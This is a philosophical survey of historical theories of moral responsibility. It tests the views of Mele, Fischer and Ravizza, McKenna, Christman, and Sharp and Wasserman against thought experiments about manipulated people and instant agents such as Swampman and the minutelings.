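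NFMR gives a sufficient condition for not being responsible. If a case fails one of its clauses, NFMR does not settle whether the agent is responsible, so it does not imply that any of these three men is. Similarly, a law that bars people under 16 from driving does not by itself entitle a 17-year-old to drive.

Mele imagines Mike, a little rascal too young to have been responsible for anything so far. Manipulators replace Mike's values overnight with those of Mickey, a very nice little boy, and the next day Mike is kind to a playmate. NFMR does not cover Mike, who has no long-standing system of values and is not responsible for the values he had. Mele is still strongly disinclined to consider him responsible for his kindness, because the manipulators implanted the values behind it without his consent, those values were very different from his old ones, and he would have had no chance of doing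 the good deed without the new ones. These reasons would apply equally to the Paul who changed over ten years, though Mele does not turn them into a general condition.

NFMR is narrow because Mele designed it only to refute the non-historical view, which doesn't require a complete theory of manipulation. Wenzel writes that accounts of this kind remind him of legal contracts, and he doubts that anyone will ever find necessary and sufficient conditions for moral responsibility. His doubt does little to undermine NFMR, because Mele does not offer it as an analysis of responsibility. However, assessing the three additional Pauls requires a broader theory.

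### Fischer and Ravizza on taking responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published such a theory in 1998. They focus on an action's "mechanism", the process that leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation or a compulsion. A person is directly responsible for an action only if this process is her own and is suitably responsive to reasons. It is suitably responsive if, roughly, it would enable her to recognise an intelligible range of reasons, including moral ones, and would lead her to act differently in response to at least some of them.

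An agent makes a process her own by taking responsibility for it, and Mele sets out three requirements for doing so. She must see herself as an agent whose choices and actions have effects in the world. She must also see herself as a fit target for reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. And she must have based these beliefs appropriately on her evidence. A child might meet the requirements gradually, without ever putting the beliefs into words, as she finds out that her pushing makes other children cry and that people are angry with her when she does it.

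On this theory, Sally was responsible for what she did before the operation because she had taken responsibility for the process that led to it. The psychologists then installed a different kind of process, for which she had not taken responsibility. A change therefore removes responsibility only if it is large enough to produce a different kind of process. A brief change of mood is too small to do this.

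But Fischer and Ravizza need to explain what makes two processes different in kind. Sally deliberated both before and after the operation. If ordinary deliberation is a single kind of process, she took responsibility for it years ago, and the theory gives no reason to excuse her. If the kind depends on which values she deliberates with, they need to specify how far someone's values can shift before she is using a new process. Otherwise we will have to decide whether Sally is responsible first, and use that verdict to decide whether her process is new.

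Phil, the kind man who believes that nobody is a fit target for resentment or gratitude, creates another problem. In the version that Fischer and Ravizza (2000) respond to in *Replies*, he is a hard determinist, someone who thinks that determinism is true and rules out free will. Fischer and Ravizza require less of people who have reflected on determinism, who need only accept that it is plausible, at first sight, that they are fit targets for these attitudes. Phil rejects even this, so before his surgery he fails the requirement, and the theory implies that he is not responsible for helping his neighbours. It is odd that a philosophical opinion should have this effect on someone who otherwise leads an ordinary, decent life.

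The surgery gives Phil the belief he lacked, but he does not form it in response to evidence, so he still does not meet all of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements. If he is still responsible for spending the next day building houses, as most readers will probably think, then the way he came to see himself as responsible matters less than they suppose. Their theory also requires a responsible person to have a certain kind of past, while Mele only rules out certain kinds of past.

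### McKenna on unsheddable values

In later work, Fischer writes that a person needs a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through her character and practical reasoning. McKenna also requires an opportunity, but only for certain values. A value is unsheddable for someone if, in normal deliberation, it is not up to her whether she has it or how strong it is when she acts or shortly before. Whether a value is unsheddable depends on the time available. Pat could perhaps make himself care less about his children over several years, but not in an afternoon, so his love for them is unsheddable when he decides about the loan.

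McKenna's condition, which De Marco quotes, applies to any unsheddable values that help produce an action. The agent is directly responsible for the action only if these values arose from a history in which she had the opportunity to critically assess, endorse and sustain them with abilities she possessed. She is therefore not directly responsible if she acquired any of them through bypassing. Pat built up his values over years and had plenty of opportunity to assess them, while Paul acquired his in his sleep.

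Mele's character Mabel helps to explain the restriction to unsheddable values. Unlike Sally and Paul, she can immediately undo any change that a manipulator makes to her mind, so if she keeps an implanted value for even a minute, that is up to her. Cyr finds it plausible that Mabel would be responsible for her actions whatever her history.

However, McKenna's condition does not require a large change, which is a problem for it. De Marco describes Jim, the star of his school's basketball team. Players from a rival school want him off the court, but they can only afford to have a neuroscientist implant one moderately strong value, for playing soccer. Jim wakes up wanting to play and joins his friends for a game that afternoon. He probably could not have got rid of the new value by then. If so, McKenna's condition implies that he is not directly responsible for joining the game, although he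 could simply have stayed at home.

Jim acquires a love of soccer through bypassing, eventually gives up basketball for it and becomes a professional. Many years later, when he is rich enough to retire, he signs a contract with a team that he knows a brutal dictatorship uses for propaganda. His love of soccer contributes to this decision, and he could not have shed it while deliberating. McKenna's condition, read strictly, still excuses him because of how he acquired that love, a result that hardly anyone will accept.

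De Marco therefore considers another reading, on which a person must have had an opportunity to assess the value at some point, even if only after acquiring it. Jim has had many such opportunities by the time he signs the contract. But Paul thought carefully about his new values before he went to get the loan, so this reading does not help without an account of which opportunities count.

### Why Mele stopped using the term

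Mele used to write about unsheddable values. De Marco mentions a condition of his from 2008 that depends on whether the agent can shed the values that lead to her action. Cyr points out that the set of sufficient conditions in Mele's 2019 book no longer includes this notion. Mele dropped it after he and McKenna had used the term to mean different things, not in response to a counterexample. He acknowledges that their exchanges "have not quite clicked", partly because of his own terminology.

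NFMR depends on what the agent was able to do, not on whether she could get rid of a value. Jim could not have stopped liking soccer by the afternoon, but he could have turned down the game, perhaps because he had basketball practice and still cared about that. Most of us have values that we could not shed today but could easily act against. A condition based on shedding therefore tends to cover many more people than one based on acting otherwise, including some, like Jim, who do not seem to need an excuse.

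### Haji and Cuypers on evaluative schemes

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers hold that an attitude is authentic or inauthentic only relative to a person's evaluative scheme. This scheme includes her standards for assessing reasons, her long-term goals, the principles she uses when she deliberates, and her motivation to act on all of these. An adult's new attitude is authentic relative to her existing scheme, provided that she acquired it in a way that engaged that scheme. Sally's old scheme played no part in producing her desire to kill, so the desire is not authentic relative to that scheme, however well it fits the one the psychologists gave her.

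Young children need separate treatment because they do not yet have a scheme for assessing anything. Parents inevitably instil some attitudes in them before they can think critically. Haji therefore distinguishes an initial childhood stage of moral agency from a later, evolved one. In the childhood stage, an instilled attitude can be acceptable as long as it does not prevent the child from becoming responsible for what she does. The stricter requirement applies once she has a scheme of her own. Mele, who has no comparable account of moral development, calls Haji's treatment of children much more ambitious than his own.

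The requirement for adults may be too strict. De Marco suspects that Haji and Cuypers are committed to the simple rule for mature agents, though perhaps no other bypassing theorists are. If so, Haji and Cuypers would have to count the bank manager as unfree, since his wariness did not come from his evaluative scheme. However, Haji has also written that the significance of a change matters. If he and Cuypers add this to the theory, they can reply that an hour of wariness leaves the manager's goals and standards unchanged, while an operation like Sally's replaces them.

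The table below compares the conditions. Only the simple rule and NFMR mention consent, so for the others the last column gives the likely effect of consent.

| Condition | What must have a history of bypassing | How large the change must be | What consent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Any attitude from which the action issues | Any size | Takes the case outside the rule |
| Mele (NFMR) | The agent's system of values, through "manipulation" | Sudden and radical, from values that excluded even the desire | Takes the case outside the condition, which leaves it undecided |
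| Fischer and Ravizza | The process that leads to the action | Enough to create a kind of process for which she has not taken responsibility | May help her to take responsibility for the new process |
| McKenna | Any unsheddable value that contributes to the action | One value may be enough | May give her an opportunity to assess the value beforehand |
| Haji and Cuypers | An adult's attitudes, relative to her evaluative scheme | Possibly any size, though Haji holds that significance matters | Lets her existing scheme play a part in the change |

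### When manipulators only erase values

De Marco uses the case of Matt to show that all these theorists are mistaken to concentrate on attitudes that a person acquires. Like Pat, Matt worked for years to become a good father. He kept some of his selfish values and often acts on them, but his daughter comes first whenever they conflict with her interests. A team of scientists wants him to borrow money for a new car rather than for her education. They realise that they don't need to implant anything, so they erase only his parental values while he sleeps. He wakes up, remembers the car he would like and takes out a loan to buy it.

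Matt seems no more responsible for this than Paul was for his loan. If anything, his excuse is better, because the scientists destroyed what he had built to keep his selfishness in check. Yet bypassing gave him none of the attitudes that led to his decision. He has had his selfish values for years, and they are no stronger than before.

The simple rule therefore does not apply to Matt. NFMR does not apply either, since his old values never stopped him from wanting a car, and any ability he has to do otherwise does not depend on implanted values. He also meets McKenna's condition, provided he had a proper opportunity to assess his selfish values when he first acquired them.

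Matt's case is a bigger problem for Mele's sufficient condition for acting freely than for NFMR, which merely leaves Matt's responsibility undecided. A person meets this sufficient condition if he acts on a rationally formed judgment about what it would be best to do, is well informed and mentally healthy, and has no compelled or coercively produced attitudes influencing that judgment. Paul does not meet it, partly because he acquired his love for his children through bypassing. But Matt only lost attitudes, so he does meet it, and the condition implies that he acted freely.

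A bypassing theorist might answer that the scientists did give Matt a new attitude, indifference towards his daughter. De Marco doubts that this is an additional attitude, since Matt's indifference may just be a lack of any feelings about her. Even if it is one, it may not have contributed to his decision. If it did, we can change the story so that the scientists also erase the indifference before he wakes up.

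His own solution is to look at the relative strength of attitudes. Matt's selfish values are exactly as strong as they were, but they no longer face opposition. Matt and Paul each acted on attitudes that had become stronger, through bypassing, relative to attitudes he previously had that would have competed with them in this decision. The restriction to this decision matters because attitudes that compete in one choice may not compete in another. Before the operation, Matt once considered whether to talk to a neighbour who believes in conspiracy theories or go to the beach with his daughter. His selfish and parental values both favoured the beach, so they did not compete in that choice.

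De Marco revises NFMR to match. The condition now requires only that the agent's old values excluded deciding on a certain type of action in a similar context of deliberation, not that they excluded the desire for it. Matt often wanted things for himself, but he would never have chosen a car over his daughter's education. The revision also removes the difficulty about how to describe Paul's loan, because the condition now depends partly on what he was choosing between. Jim still does not meet the condition, since nothing in his old values would have kept him from joining a game of soccer.

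McKenna's condition needs a further adjustment if it allows a person to assess a value at any time before she acts. Years before the operation, Matt assessed his selfish values and judged them so harshly that he spent a long time building up others to overrule them. That assessment can't make him responsible for buying the car, because he made it while he still had the values that the scientists later erased. For Matt, the relevant opportunity has to come after the operation, when he can judge his values using only what the scientists left him.

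## Reflection on implanted values and the return of responsibility

Like Matt, a person whose values someone else has replaced must judge the new ones with whatever the manipulators left her. Some historical theorists still think her judgment matters a great deal. They ask what she would think of her new value if she knew how she had acquired it. If Sally found out about the psychologists and recoiled from her wish to kill, she could plausibly say the wish was never really hers. This would be harder to say if she didn't much mind.

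### Christman on accepting one's own history

This kind of test comes from work on autonomy, or self-government. Autonomy overlaps with responsibility but isn't the same thing, since a person may be to blame for what she does under the influence of a desire she no longer governs. In 1991 John Christman proposed three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire, and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes them before criticising the account. In plain words:

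1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Suppose a girl spends her Saturdays in her aunt's bakery and slowly comes to want to be a baker. She never notices this, but if she had, she would have been happy to let it continue. On Christman's account, her desire is autonomous, but Sally's desire to kill is not, because Sally would surely have resisted the psychologists if she had been awake and understood what they were doing.

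Mele objected that a desire can begin autonomously and stop being autonomous later. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience from the inside. She succeeds, but later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she can't. Although Alice approved of every step that led to her addiction, she is not governing herself now. Mele therefore suggested a further requirement about the present. A person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best.

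Weimer thinks this requirement is too weak. He describes a second addict who has exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, so she could give up heroin if she judged that she should. But her addiction prevents her from making that judgment. She thinks only about the high or the next fix, and if she tried to reflect, she would lose concentration or persuade herself that everything was under control. She meets Mele's requirement, but she seems as stuck as Alice. Weimer concludes that an autonomous person must also be able and disposed to recognise when she has reason to reconsider a desire.

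Christman changed his account in response to criticism. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he extended it from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. He made a more important change in a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. In 1991 he had required a person to accept the process that formed her, but in this essay he asks whether she would accept the trait itself once she knew about the process. A woman may think her parents were too strict and still be content with the character their strictness gave her. Christman sees no reason to call her traits non-autonomous just because she disapproves of how her parents produced them.

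His example of someone who fails the new test is a devoted revolutionary. She has suppressed the memory of being tortured by kidnappers, but that torture is the only reason she remains so committed to the cause. If learning this would lead her to disavow her commitment, her autonomy is in question even while she doesn't know why she is committed.

Disavowal here requires more than doubt. A person is alienated from a trait, in Christman's sense, when she feels bad about it, feels constricted by it as if by something external, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Christman thinks it is normal, and perhaps healthy, to regard parts of oneself with ironic acceptance, so unlike Frankfurt he does not require wholeheartedness. But he does require that a person be able to change any trait she feels alienated from, which addresses Alice's case. He also excludes reflection influenced by factors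 that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops someone from considering alternatives, and an education that leaves her hardly able to raise questions. The exclusion for drugs would cover Weimer's second addict.

Weimer describes the revised account as sensitive to history but no longer strictly historical, because it depends on what the person would think in an imagined situation. It can still distinguish between two people with the same mind, because Pat would presumably be pleased to hear about his years of self-improvement, while Paul might be appalled to hear about the scientists. But Weimer points out that the person's present psychology determines how she would react, so anyone who can rewrite that psychology may be able to rewrite the reaction too.

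### Sharp and Wasserman's version

Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Historicism, and Moral Responsibility*, turned Christman's idea into a condition on responsibility, which they call the history-sensitive reflection view. De Marco quotes it in full. An agent is fully responsible for actions that come from a psychological characteristic only if she meets these requirements:

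- She is competent. For example, she is capable of critical reflection and self-control, and she responds to reasons.
- If she reflected critically on the characteristic, in a sustained way and under a variety of conditions, with an adequate description of how it arose, she would not be alienated from it. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the characteristic can't have a place in an acceptable story of her life, given the identity that holds that life together over time.
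- No factor that distorts reflection constrains the reflection we are imagining.

Christman includes a variety of conditions because a person might accept almost anything about herself on a good day, and he wanted acceptance that is not "idiosyncratic or fleeting". He includes the story of her life because a trait can be attractive in isolation but impossible to reconcile with everything else she has been and done.

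The condition concerns only full responsibility, the degree that typical adults have. Someone who doesn't meet it may still be responsible to some extent. Meeting it also doesn't guarantee full responsibility, because a person may fall short for another reason, such as not knowing what her action would lead to.

Sharp and Wasserman's main example is Generous Jane (not the friend whom Judith punches), who has devoted her life to alleviating poverty and wholeheartedly endorses that commitment. While she is under anaesthesia for surgery, a neurosurgeon secretly gives her new desires, including desires about which desires to have. She wakes up a miser who thinks her generosity was misguided and wholeheartedly endorses her new desire to refuse help to the needy. Sharp and Wasserman expect many people to feel that she is much less responsible than an ordinary miser for what she does next.

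Jane isn't alienated from her miserliness, because the surgeon also changed the attitudes with which she judges it. But suppose she still has her old aversion to people secretly altering her desires. If she learned what the surgeon had done and thought about it for long enough, she would come to feel alienated from the miserliness. She is therefore not fully responsible for her miserly actions, even if she never finds out.

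This explanation is appealing because it treats Jane's own view of the matter as decisive and doesn't require a manipulator. If an electromagnetic storm had made her a miser, she could reflect on the storm instead. It also explains why some people who change suddenly seem fully responsible. On Sharp and Wasserman's view, someone who resents the intervention that changed her but finds the result congenial can be fully responsible for acting on it.

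The view inherits some problems from Christman's. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds that Christman moves between ordinary alienation, in which a person does not fully support a trait, and deep alienation, which threatens her ability to function as a unified agent. If ordinary alienation is enough to reduce responsibility, then very few people are fully responsible for anything they do out of impatience or vanity. If only deep alienation counts, Jane might not qualify, since she could regret her miserliness without falling apart. Quante also argues that a person who judges one of her own traits harshly is exercising her autonomy, so the judgment does not show that she lacks it.

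According to a review of Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement for autonomy. Someone could never ask what a good life is and still count as fully autonomous, provided that she would have been satisfied with her commitments if she had examined them. This objection matters less for responsibility, because we often blame unreflective people.

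### A slightly more thorough surgeon

The obvious challenge to the test is a version of Jane whom the surgeon has also altered so that she would never repudiate her miserliness, whatever she learned about its origin. Sharp and Wasserman reply that this Jane is no longer competent, because the surgeon has removed her ability to repudiate her traits, which is essential to reflecting on them properly. Her reflection would also be distorted in Christman's sense, since its result is guaranteed.

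De Marco therefore imagines Sadie, who is just like generous Jane except that the surgeon also weakens her aversion to having her desires altered in this way, without removing it. Sadie can still repudiate her miserliness, even because of where it came from, and she might well resent the surgery if she learned about it. But her aversion is now too weak for her to feel alienated from the miserliness in any of the situations the test covers.

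Sadie passes the test, so the test gives no reason to think she is less than fully responsible. Yet she hardly seems more responsible than Jane. De Marco makes the same change to the story of Sally, the sweet woman with a killer's values, so that she would be angry to learn about the psychologists but would not feel alienated from her desire to kill George. She too seems, at the very least, less than fully responsible for killing him.

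Some readers may think that Jane has an excuse and Sadie does not. De Marco asks them why, if the surgeon's interference with Jane is a problem, a little more interference should remove the problem. He admits that this question won't convince everybody, but it puts these readers in the uncomfortable position of saying that a surgeon can make his victim fully to blame by working more carefully.

Sadie is able to repudiate her miserliness, so Sharp and Wasserman can't say that her reflection is distorted on the grounds that she lacks this ability. They might tighten the definition of the ability, so that a person has it only if she would actually repudiate the trait in at least one of the relevant situations. But the test also requires that she would not be alienated from the trait in any of them. Nobody could meet both requirements, so nobody would ever be fully responsible, and Jane could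 not be less responsible than ordinary misers.

Nobody interferes while Sadie reflects, either. The surgeon finished before she woke up, and by stipulation she can reflect as well as people who are fully responsible for being mean. Unlike drugs, intimidation or a stifling education, the surgery didn't damage her ability to think things through, though she starts from attitudes that the surgeon tampered with.

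A more promising reply is that the surgeon weakened Sadie's aversion in order to get this result. Christman similarly adds that autonomous reflection must not be merely the product of manipulative forces. De Marco answers with a case in which a storm happens to change Sadie in exactly the same way. Her excuse seems just as good there, even though nobody intended the change.

Sharp and Wasserman could drop the reference to intentions and say that reflection is distorted whenever it relies on attitudes that bypassing produced or greatly changed. This would deal with both the surgeon and the storm. However, bypassing would then explain why Sadie is less responsible, and her hypothetical reaction to her history would explain very little, so the test would become a version of the view it was supposed to replace.

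### Values before and after the change

Sadie's case is an instance of a general difficulty that Quante raises about hypothetical reflection. We have to imagine the person reflecting by some standard. If we use her present standards, and those are the problem, she will accept a trait she ought to reject. If we use general standards of what is reasonable to accept, we lose the connection with her in particular, which was the reason for asking what she would think.

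The values Sadie held before the operation offer a way to avoid this problem, because the surgeon did not produce them. Christman arguably relied on such values in his original account, which tested whether a person would have resisted the process if she had attended to it. Sadie cared about the poor and hated the idea of someone altering her desires, so she would have resisted the surgeon from the start. Christman then changed the test to consider the result instead of the process. This let him explain why the woman with strict parents is autonomous, but it also made Sadie count as autonomous.

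Bypassing theorists also look to the person's earlier values, but they object that those values played no actual part in producing the change. They don't need to work out what she would have thought of it. When someone uses her capacities for mental control, she assesses a new attitude in light of what she already cares about, so a process that bypasses those capacities also leaves out the values she had at the time. De Marco uses this point to answer Sharp and Wasserman's charge that bypassing conditions are "fully external" to the agent and ignore what she values. The conditions do take account of the values she already had, without relying on those the manipulators gave her.

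In practice the two approaches often agree, but they treat the same facts differently. Sharp and Wasserman treat the suddenness of a change as evidence that the person would feel alienated from the result, and a lack of consent as a sign that she would be less likely to accept it. On their view, neither reduces responsibility in itself. On a bypassing view, if the change is of the right sort, a lack of consent is part of what makes her less responsible. So if we discovered that a woman who had never agreed to an operation would be content with its effects, Sharp and Wasserman would lose their reason for excusing her, but a bypassing theorist might still have one.

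De Marco expects a complete theory to say that a person's endorsement of an attitude, or her alienation from it, affects how responsible she is. But he thinks her contentment with the attitude should count for less if it is due to other attitudes that she acquired through bypassing. This seems right, and it suggests that a reflection test works better as one part of a theory than as the whole of its historical part.

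### Judith's urge and how she can become responsible for it

Hardly anyone would say that Jim, who is still playing soccer decades after the neuroscientist's visit, still has an excuse. But manipulation would excuse a person for life if responsibility depended only on how she acquired her values. Most of the literature concerns what people do within a day or so of being manipulated. De Marco considers the longer term, and separates easy cases from hard ones by asking what the person can use to judge her new attitudes.

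Judith's case is easy, because she can judge her urge to punch her friend by her own values. De Marco makes two suggestions about her, partly inspired by Fischer. If she considers the desire and decides that she does not want to change it significantly, she can act on it freely from then on. If she decides that she ought to weaken it or get rid of it, then for as long as she thinks so, she does not act freely on it if both of these are true:

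- (a) she has not had the opportunity to modify or eliminate it;
- (b) she has not had the opportunity to learn how to resist it reliably in situations like the one she is in.

On the morning after the manipulation, Judith has had neither opportunity. Six months later, she might still hate the urge and not have managed to lose it, but she would have had plenty of time to discover that it passes if she leaves the room. If she then stays and punches her friend, De Marco's conditions no longer excuse her. The conditions refer to opportunities, so never having bothered to practise would not excuse her either.

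If Judith examines the urge by her own standards and decides to keep it, she uses the capacities for mental control that the manipulators prevented her from using when they implanted it. She can therefore become responsible at once by approving of the urge, even though disapproving of it leaves her excused for longer.

De Marco describes similar cases involving drugs that change offenders' attitudes. One woman already believed that she should avoid harming people, but she often failed to notice when she was doing so. A drug increases her empathy, and now she notices. She can quickly endorse the change because of her earlier belief, and she then acts freely on her new empathy. A man who took pride in his aggression is in a worse position when a drug makes him calm. He rejects the change because of his old values, like Judith when she hates her urge. How soon he acts freely depends on whether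 he gets a real chance to undo his new calm or resist it.

### Paul after a year

Paul's case is hard because he has only other implanted values to guide him when he assesses his love for his children. More time does not obviously help, since he could reassess that love every morning for a year using the same values. So the opportunity that Fischer and McKenna require must presumably involve more than time to think.

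De Marco adapts an answer from Mele's *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020), a reply to Cyr. Suppose Paul had always valued his own happiness above everything else, and the scientists did not change this value. Over the following year, he learns that nothing makes him as happy as his children's welfare and his relationship with them. He now embraces his parental values as part of a package that supports what he has always valued most. He still can't refuse to make certain sacrifices for his daughter, but he now has his own reason to be that kind of person.

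Mele allowed for something like this in 1995. As Weimer reports, Mele's account of autonomy then treated an attitude as compelled if the person acquired it through bypassing and could not practically shed it. He made an exception for anyone who had, now or earlier, other attitudes that would support her identifying with it. Those supporting attitudes could not themselves be unsheddable products of bypassing that she had not asked for. The later story adds that Paul discovers the connection and embraces his values because of it. This addition matters because Paul already valued his happiness on the first morning, when he did not yet know that his children would be its source.

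The story is plausible, but the support it gives Paul depends more on the scientists than it first appears. His children make him so happy largely because the scientists made him love them. Before the operation he had the same children and the same desire to be happy, but he wanted a new car. So although he judges his parental values by a standard he already had, the scientists helped produce the evidence that those values meet it. A bypassing theorist can reply that Paul's assessment no longer depends wholly on what the scientists implanted, and that ordinary people also learn what makes them happy by living with attachments they did not choose. She would still have to say how much of the assessment must be Paul's own.

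De Marco gives a similar sketch for Sadie. If she came to accept her miserliness after assessing it with attitudes she had before the surgery, she could become as responsible for it as a typical miser. Perhaps she had always valued her independence and comes to see her savings as a way to protect it. This differs from what Sharp and Wasserman require, because Sadie has to make the assessment herself, using attitudes that predate the surgery. Her return to full responsibility might also be gradual. De Marco notes that people can have more or less opportunity to evaluate and modify an attitude, so Sadie may be partly responsible for acting on her miserliness well before she is fully responsible.

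These sketches depend on some important value having survived. De Marco writes that no bypassing theorist has yet developed a full solution to the hard cases, and a variant of Sally's case shows how hard they can be. Suppose that the psychologists never undid their work, that none of her old values survived, and that she spent the next thirty years as a contented killer. She would have had many chances to reflect, but always starting from Chuck's values or from something she had acquired under their influence. If she needs an old value to judge by, she will never be responsible for any of the killings. If thirty years of living with the new values is enough without one, the theorist has to explain why a day is not. Sally does still remember being kind and what she used to care about, but it is unclear whether she could judge her new values by old ones she only remembers.

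## Agents without a past and the case for ignoring history

However long Sally lives as a killer, historical theorists can still point to the kind woman she used to be. Philosophers have also imagined instant agents, who come into existence with a full adult psychology and no past actions. Nothing can have gone wrong or right in an instant agent's history, so whether she could be responsible for the first thing she does affects what a historical theorist can sensibly require.

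### Positive and negative conditions

Historical theorists disagree about whether a responsible agent needs a good past or only has to lack a bad one. A positive condition requires a certain kind of past, as a sunburn does. Fischer and Ravizza propose one. They think a person must have come to see herself, in response to evidence, as a fit target for resentment and gratitude. A negative condition, such as the one that follows from NFMR, only rules out certain pasts. Untrodden snow meets a condition of this kind, since it can have landed a second ago as long as nobody has walked on it.

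Mele points out that under any positive condition, no possible agent could be responsible for her first action, because she would have no past as an agent when she performed it. A negative condition leaves open whether she could be responsible. Adding to NFMR that a responsible agent must have acted at least once before would make it a positive condition, but Mele thinks this would add very little to our understanding of responsibility.

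### Athena, Swampman and the minutelings

In 1995 Mele described Athena, who appears by magic with many beliefs, desires and values. She can get rid of any value instantly, so keeping one for even a moment is up to her. It therefore seems that she could be responsible for acting on it as soon as she exists. Mele claims that if Athena is possible, responsibility does not require a past, but he has never claimed that she is possible.

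The main reason to doubt that she is comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman. In Davidson's 1987 story, lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson, who was writing about thought rather than blame, believed that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's past contact with the world. Since the copy has had none, he concluded that it has no thoughts. Acting requires beliefs and desires, so if Davidson was right, neither Swampman nor Athena can act when they first appear, and neither can be responsible for anything.

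This would rescue positive conditions, but only trivially. No instant agent would be responsible for her first action, simply because she would not yet be an agent, and we would learn more about agency than about responsibility. The problem may also be avoidable. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, reports David Zimmerman's suggestion that a creator with an ordinary past could pass on the content of his own thoughts to the agent he creates.

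Mele's minutelings get their thoughts in a similar way. Technicians keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years and exercise their muscles every day. They then give each body a copy of an actual person's complete psychology, with false memories to match the person's real ones. The resulting minuteling is conscious for the first time and can live for no more than a minute. Mele imagines that a minuteling and his original, a normal and responsible person, face the same morally significant decision at the same moment. Since their psychologies and situations match, a non-historical theorist has to treat them alike.

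Personal identity complicates this case. If the minuteling and his original are the same person in two places at once, that person first acted long ago, so the minuteling is not an instant agent. Mele believes they are two people, but he has no view on whether the minuteling is responsible. He suspects that stories about instant agents are hard to judge because they combine things that do not normally go together. The first action a child is even partly responsible for is usually trivial, such as helping a playmate find his shoes, while an instant agent in a philosopher's story may commit a gruesome murder. He also suggests a principle that might explain the hesitation, which is that perhaps someone who has no responsibility for any part of the internal condition she acts from can't be fully responsible for the action, though she might be responsible to some degree.

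### From Suzie Instant to Beth

Athena has far more control over her values than any human being. McKenna (2012) therefore uses a psychologically ordinary instant agent in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*. A god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old who falsely remembers getting a pony for her twelfth birthday. Some of her values are unsheddable, and she is proud of the years of effort she thinks she put into them. She acts on one of these values when she could have done otherwise.

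The same god also creates Suzie Normal as a zygote and leaves her to grow up in the usual way. At thirty she happens to match Suzie Instant exactly and makes the same choice. McKenna argues that compatibilists can hardly deny that Suzie Normal is responsible. It then seems arbitrary to excuse Suzie Instant merely because the causes of her action operated in an instant rather than over thirty years.

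McKenna has Suzie Instant choose between working on an article all weekend and going to her beloved sister's wedding, but she has no sister. False beliefs of this sort might excuse her. But Haji and Cuypers have pointed out that the argument needs only an action that does not depend on such beliefs, so we could instead have her find a stranger's wallet and decide what to do with it.

If Suzie Instant is responsible because of her present condition alone, so is anyone else in that condition. We can suppose that she matches Ann, the industrious philosopher, and therefore also Beth after the brainwashing. Beth would then be responsible too. (McKenna assumes that Ann and Beth could each have done otherwise, because he wants to test direct responsibility.) But someone who is certain that Beth is not responsible can reverse the argument and conclude that Suzie isn't either. McKenna is drawn to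 both sides and remains undecided.

A negative condition offers a way to keep both verdicts, because Beth has a bad past and Suzie has no past at all. McKenna thinks this position is less stable than it looks. He imagines a version of Ann who absorbed the values of her parents, both obsessive professors, without ever questioning them, and who made no effort to become what she is. Brainwashers who replaced her values would not be destroying a character she had built, but McKenna suggests that they would be taking away her opportunity to shape her values for herself, which she had even though she never used it. If this is why bypassing matters, a responsible agent must have had such an opportunity. Suzie Instant never had one, so she and Beth would both have an excuse.

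A defender of a negative condition can explain this Ann's excuse differently. The brainwashers gave her values far removed from her old ones, and without these new values she would have been very unlikely to act as she did. Nothing like this happened to Suzie. McKenna's reason for caring about bypassing is attractive, but it isn't the only one.

### Whether responsibility requires a past

An instant agent who already sees herself as a fit target for resentment and gratitude is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's condition. A non-historical theorist can agree that responsible people need this view of themselves but deny that its origin matters. Mele thinks Fischer and Ravizza must then show either that such an agent is impossible or that the view can't play its role in responsibility unless it is partly a response to the consequences of her own past actions.

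Phil's case already gives us reason to doubt that the origin of this view of himself matters much. Surgeons implanted the view, but he kept the kindness that led him to help, whereas Sally lost the values that would have stopped her. The contrast suggests that manipulation cases support the claim that certain pasts rule out responsibility. Mele argues that Fischer and Ravizza need something more to show that a responsible agent must have a past at all.

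Fischer (2021), in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, agrees with Mele that responsibility is historical but defends a positive condition by comparing responsibility with other historical phenomena. He grants, for the sake of argument, that instant agents are possible. A comparison with sunburn can favour a positive condition. Skin that came into existence already red would not be sunburnt, even though nothing had ever harmed it, and an instant agent might likewise fail to be responsible even though nobody had manipulated her. But being untrodden is also a historical property, and snow has it as long as nobody has walked on it. We would need an independent reason to think that responsibility is more like sunburn than like being untrodden.

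McKenna (2021), in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, suggests a minimal positive requirement. A responsible agent must have a history in which nothing happened to defeat her responsibility, such as severe manipulation, but she need not have done anything in particular during it. It is hard to find counterexamples among ordinary people, since they all have histories, but the requirement doesn't explain why an instant agent's lack of one should matter. Requiring that agents have had an opportunity to shape their values would explain this better, but McKenna acknowledged in 2012 that this stronger requirement might excuse many ordinary people. It is unclear how many people ever get a real opportunity to assess their values, and those who do often know too little to foresee what they will become.

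### The first action for which a child is responsible

A newborn is responsible for nothing, so if anyone is ever responsible for something, there must be a first time that they are. Children act for years before then, so they are not instant agents. But like instant agents, they are not responsible for the values they start with.

Mele's example is Mickey, the very nice little boy whose values the manipulators gave to Mike. Mickey has known for some time that his actions have effects, and he has very recently come to see himself as an appropriate target for resentment and gratitude. When he does something kind for a playmate, he may be responsible for an action for the first time, although Mele allows that there could be a grey area.

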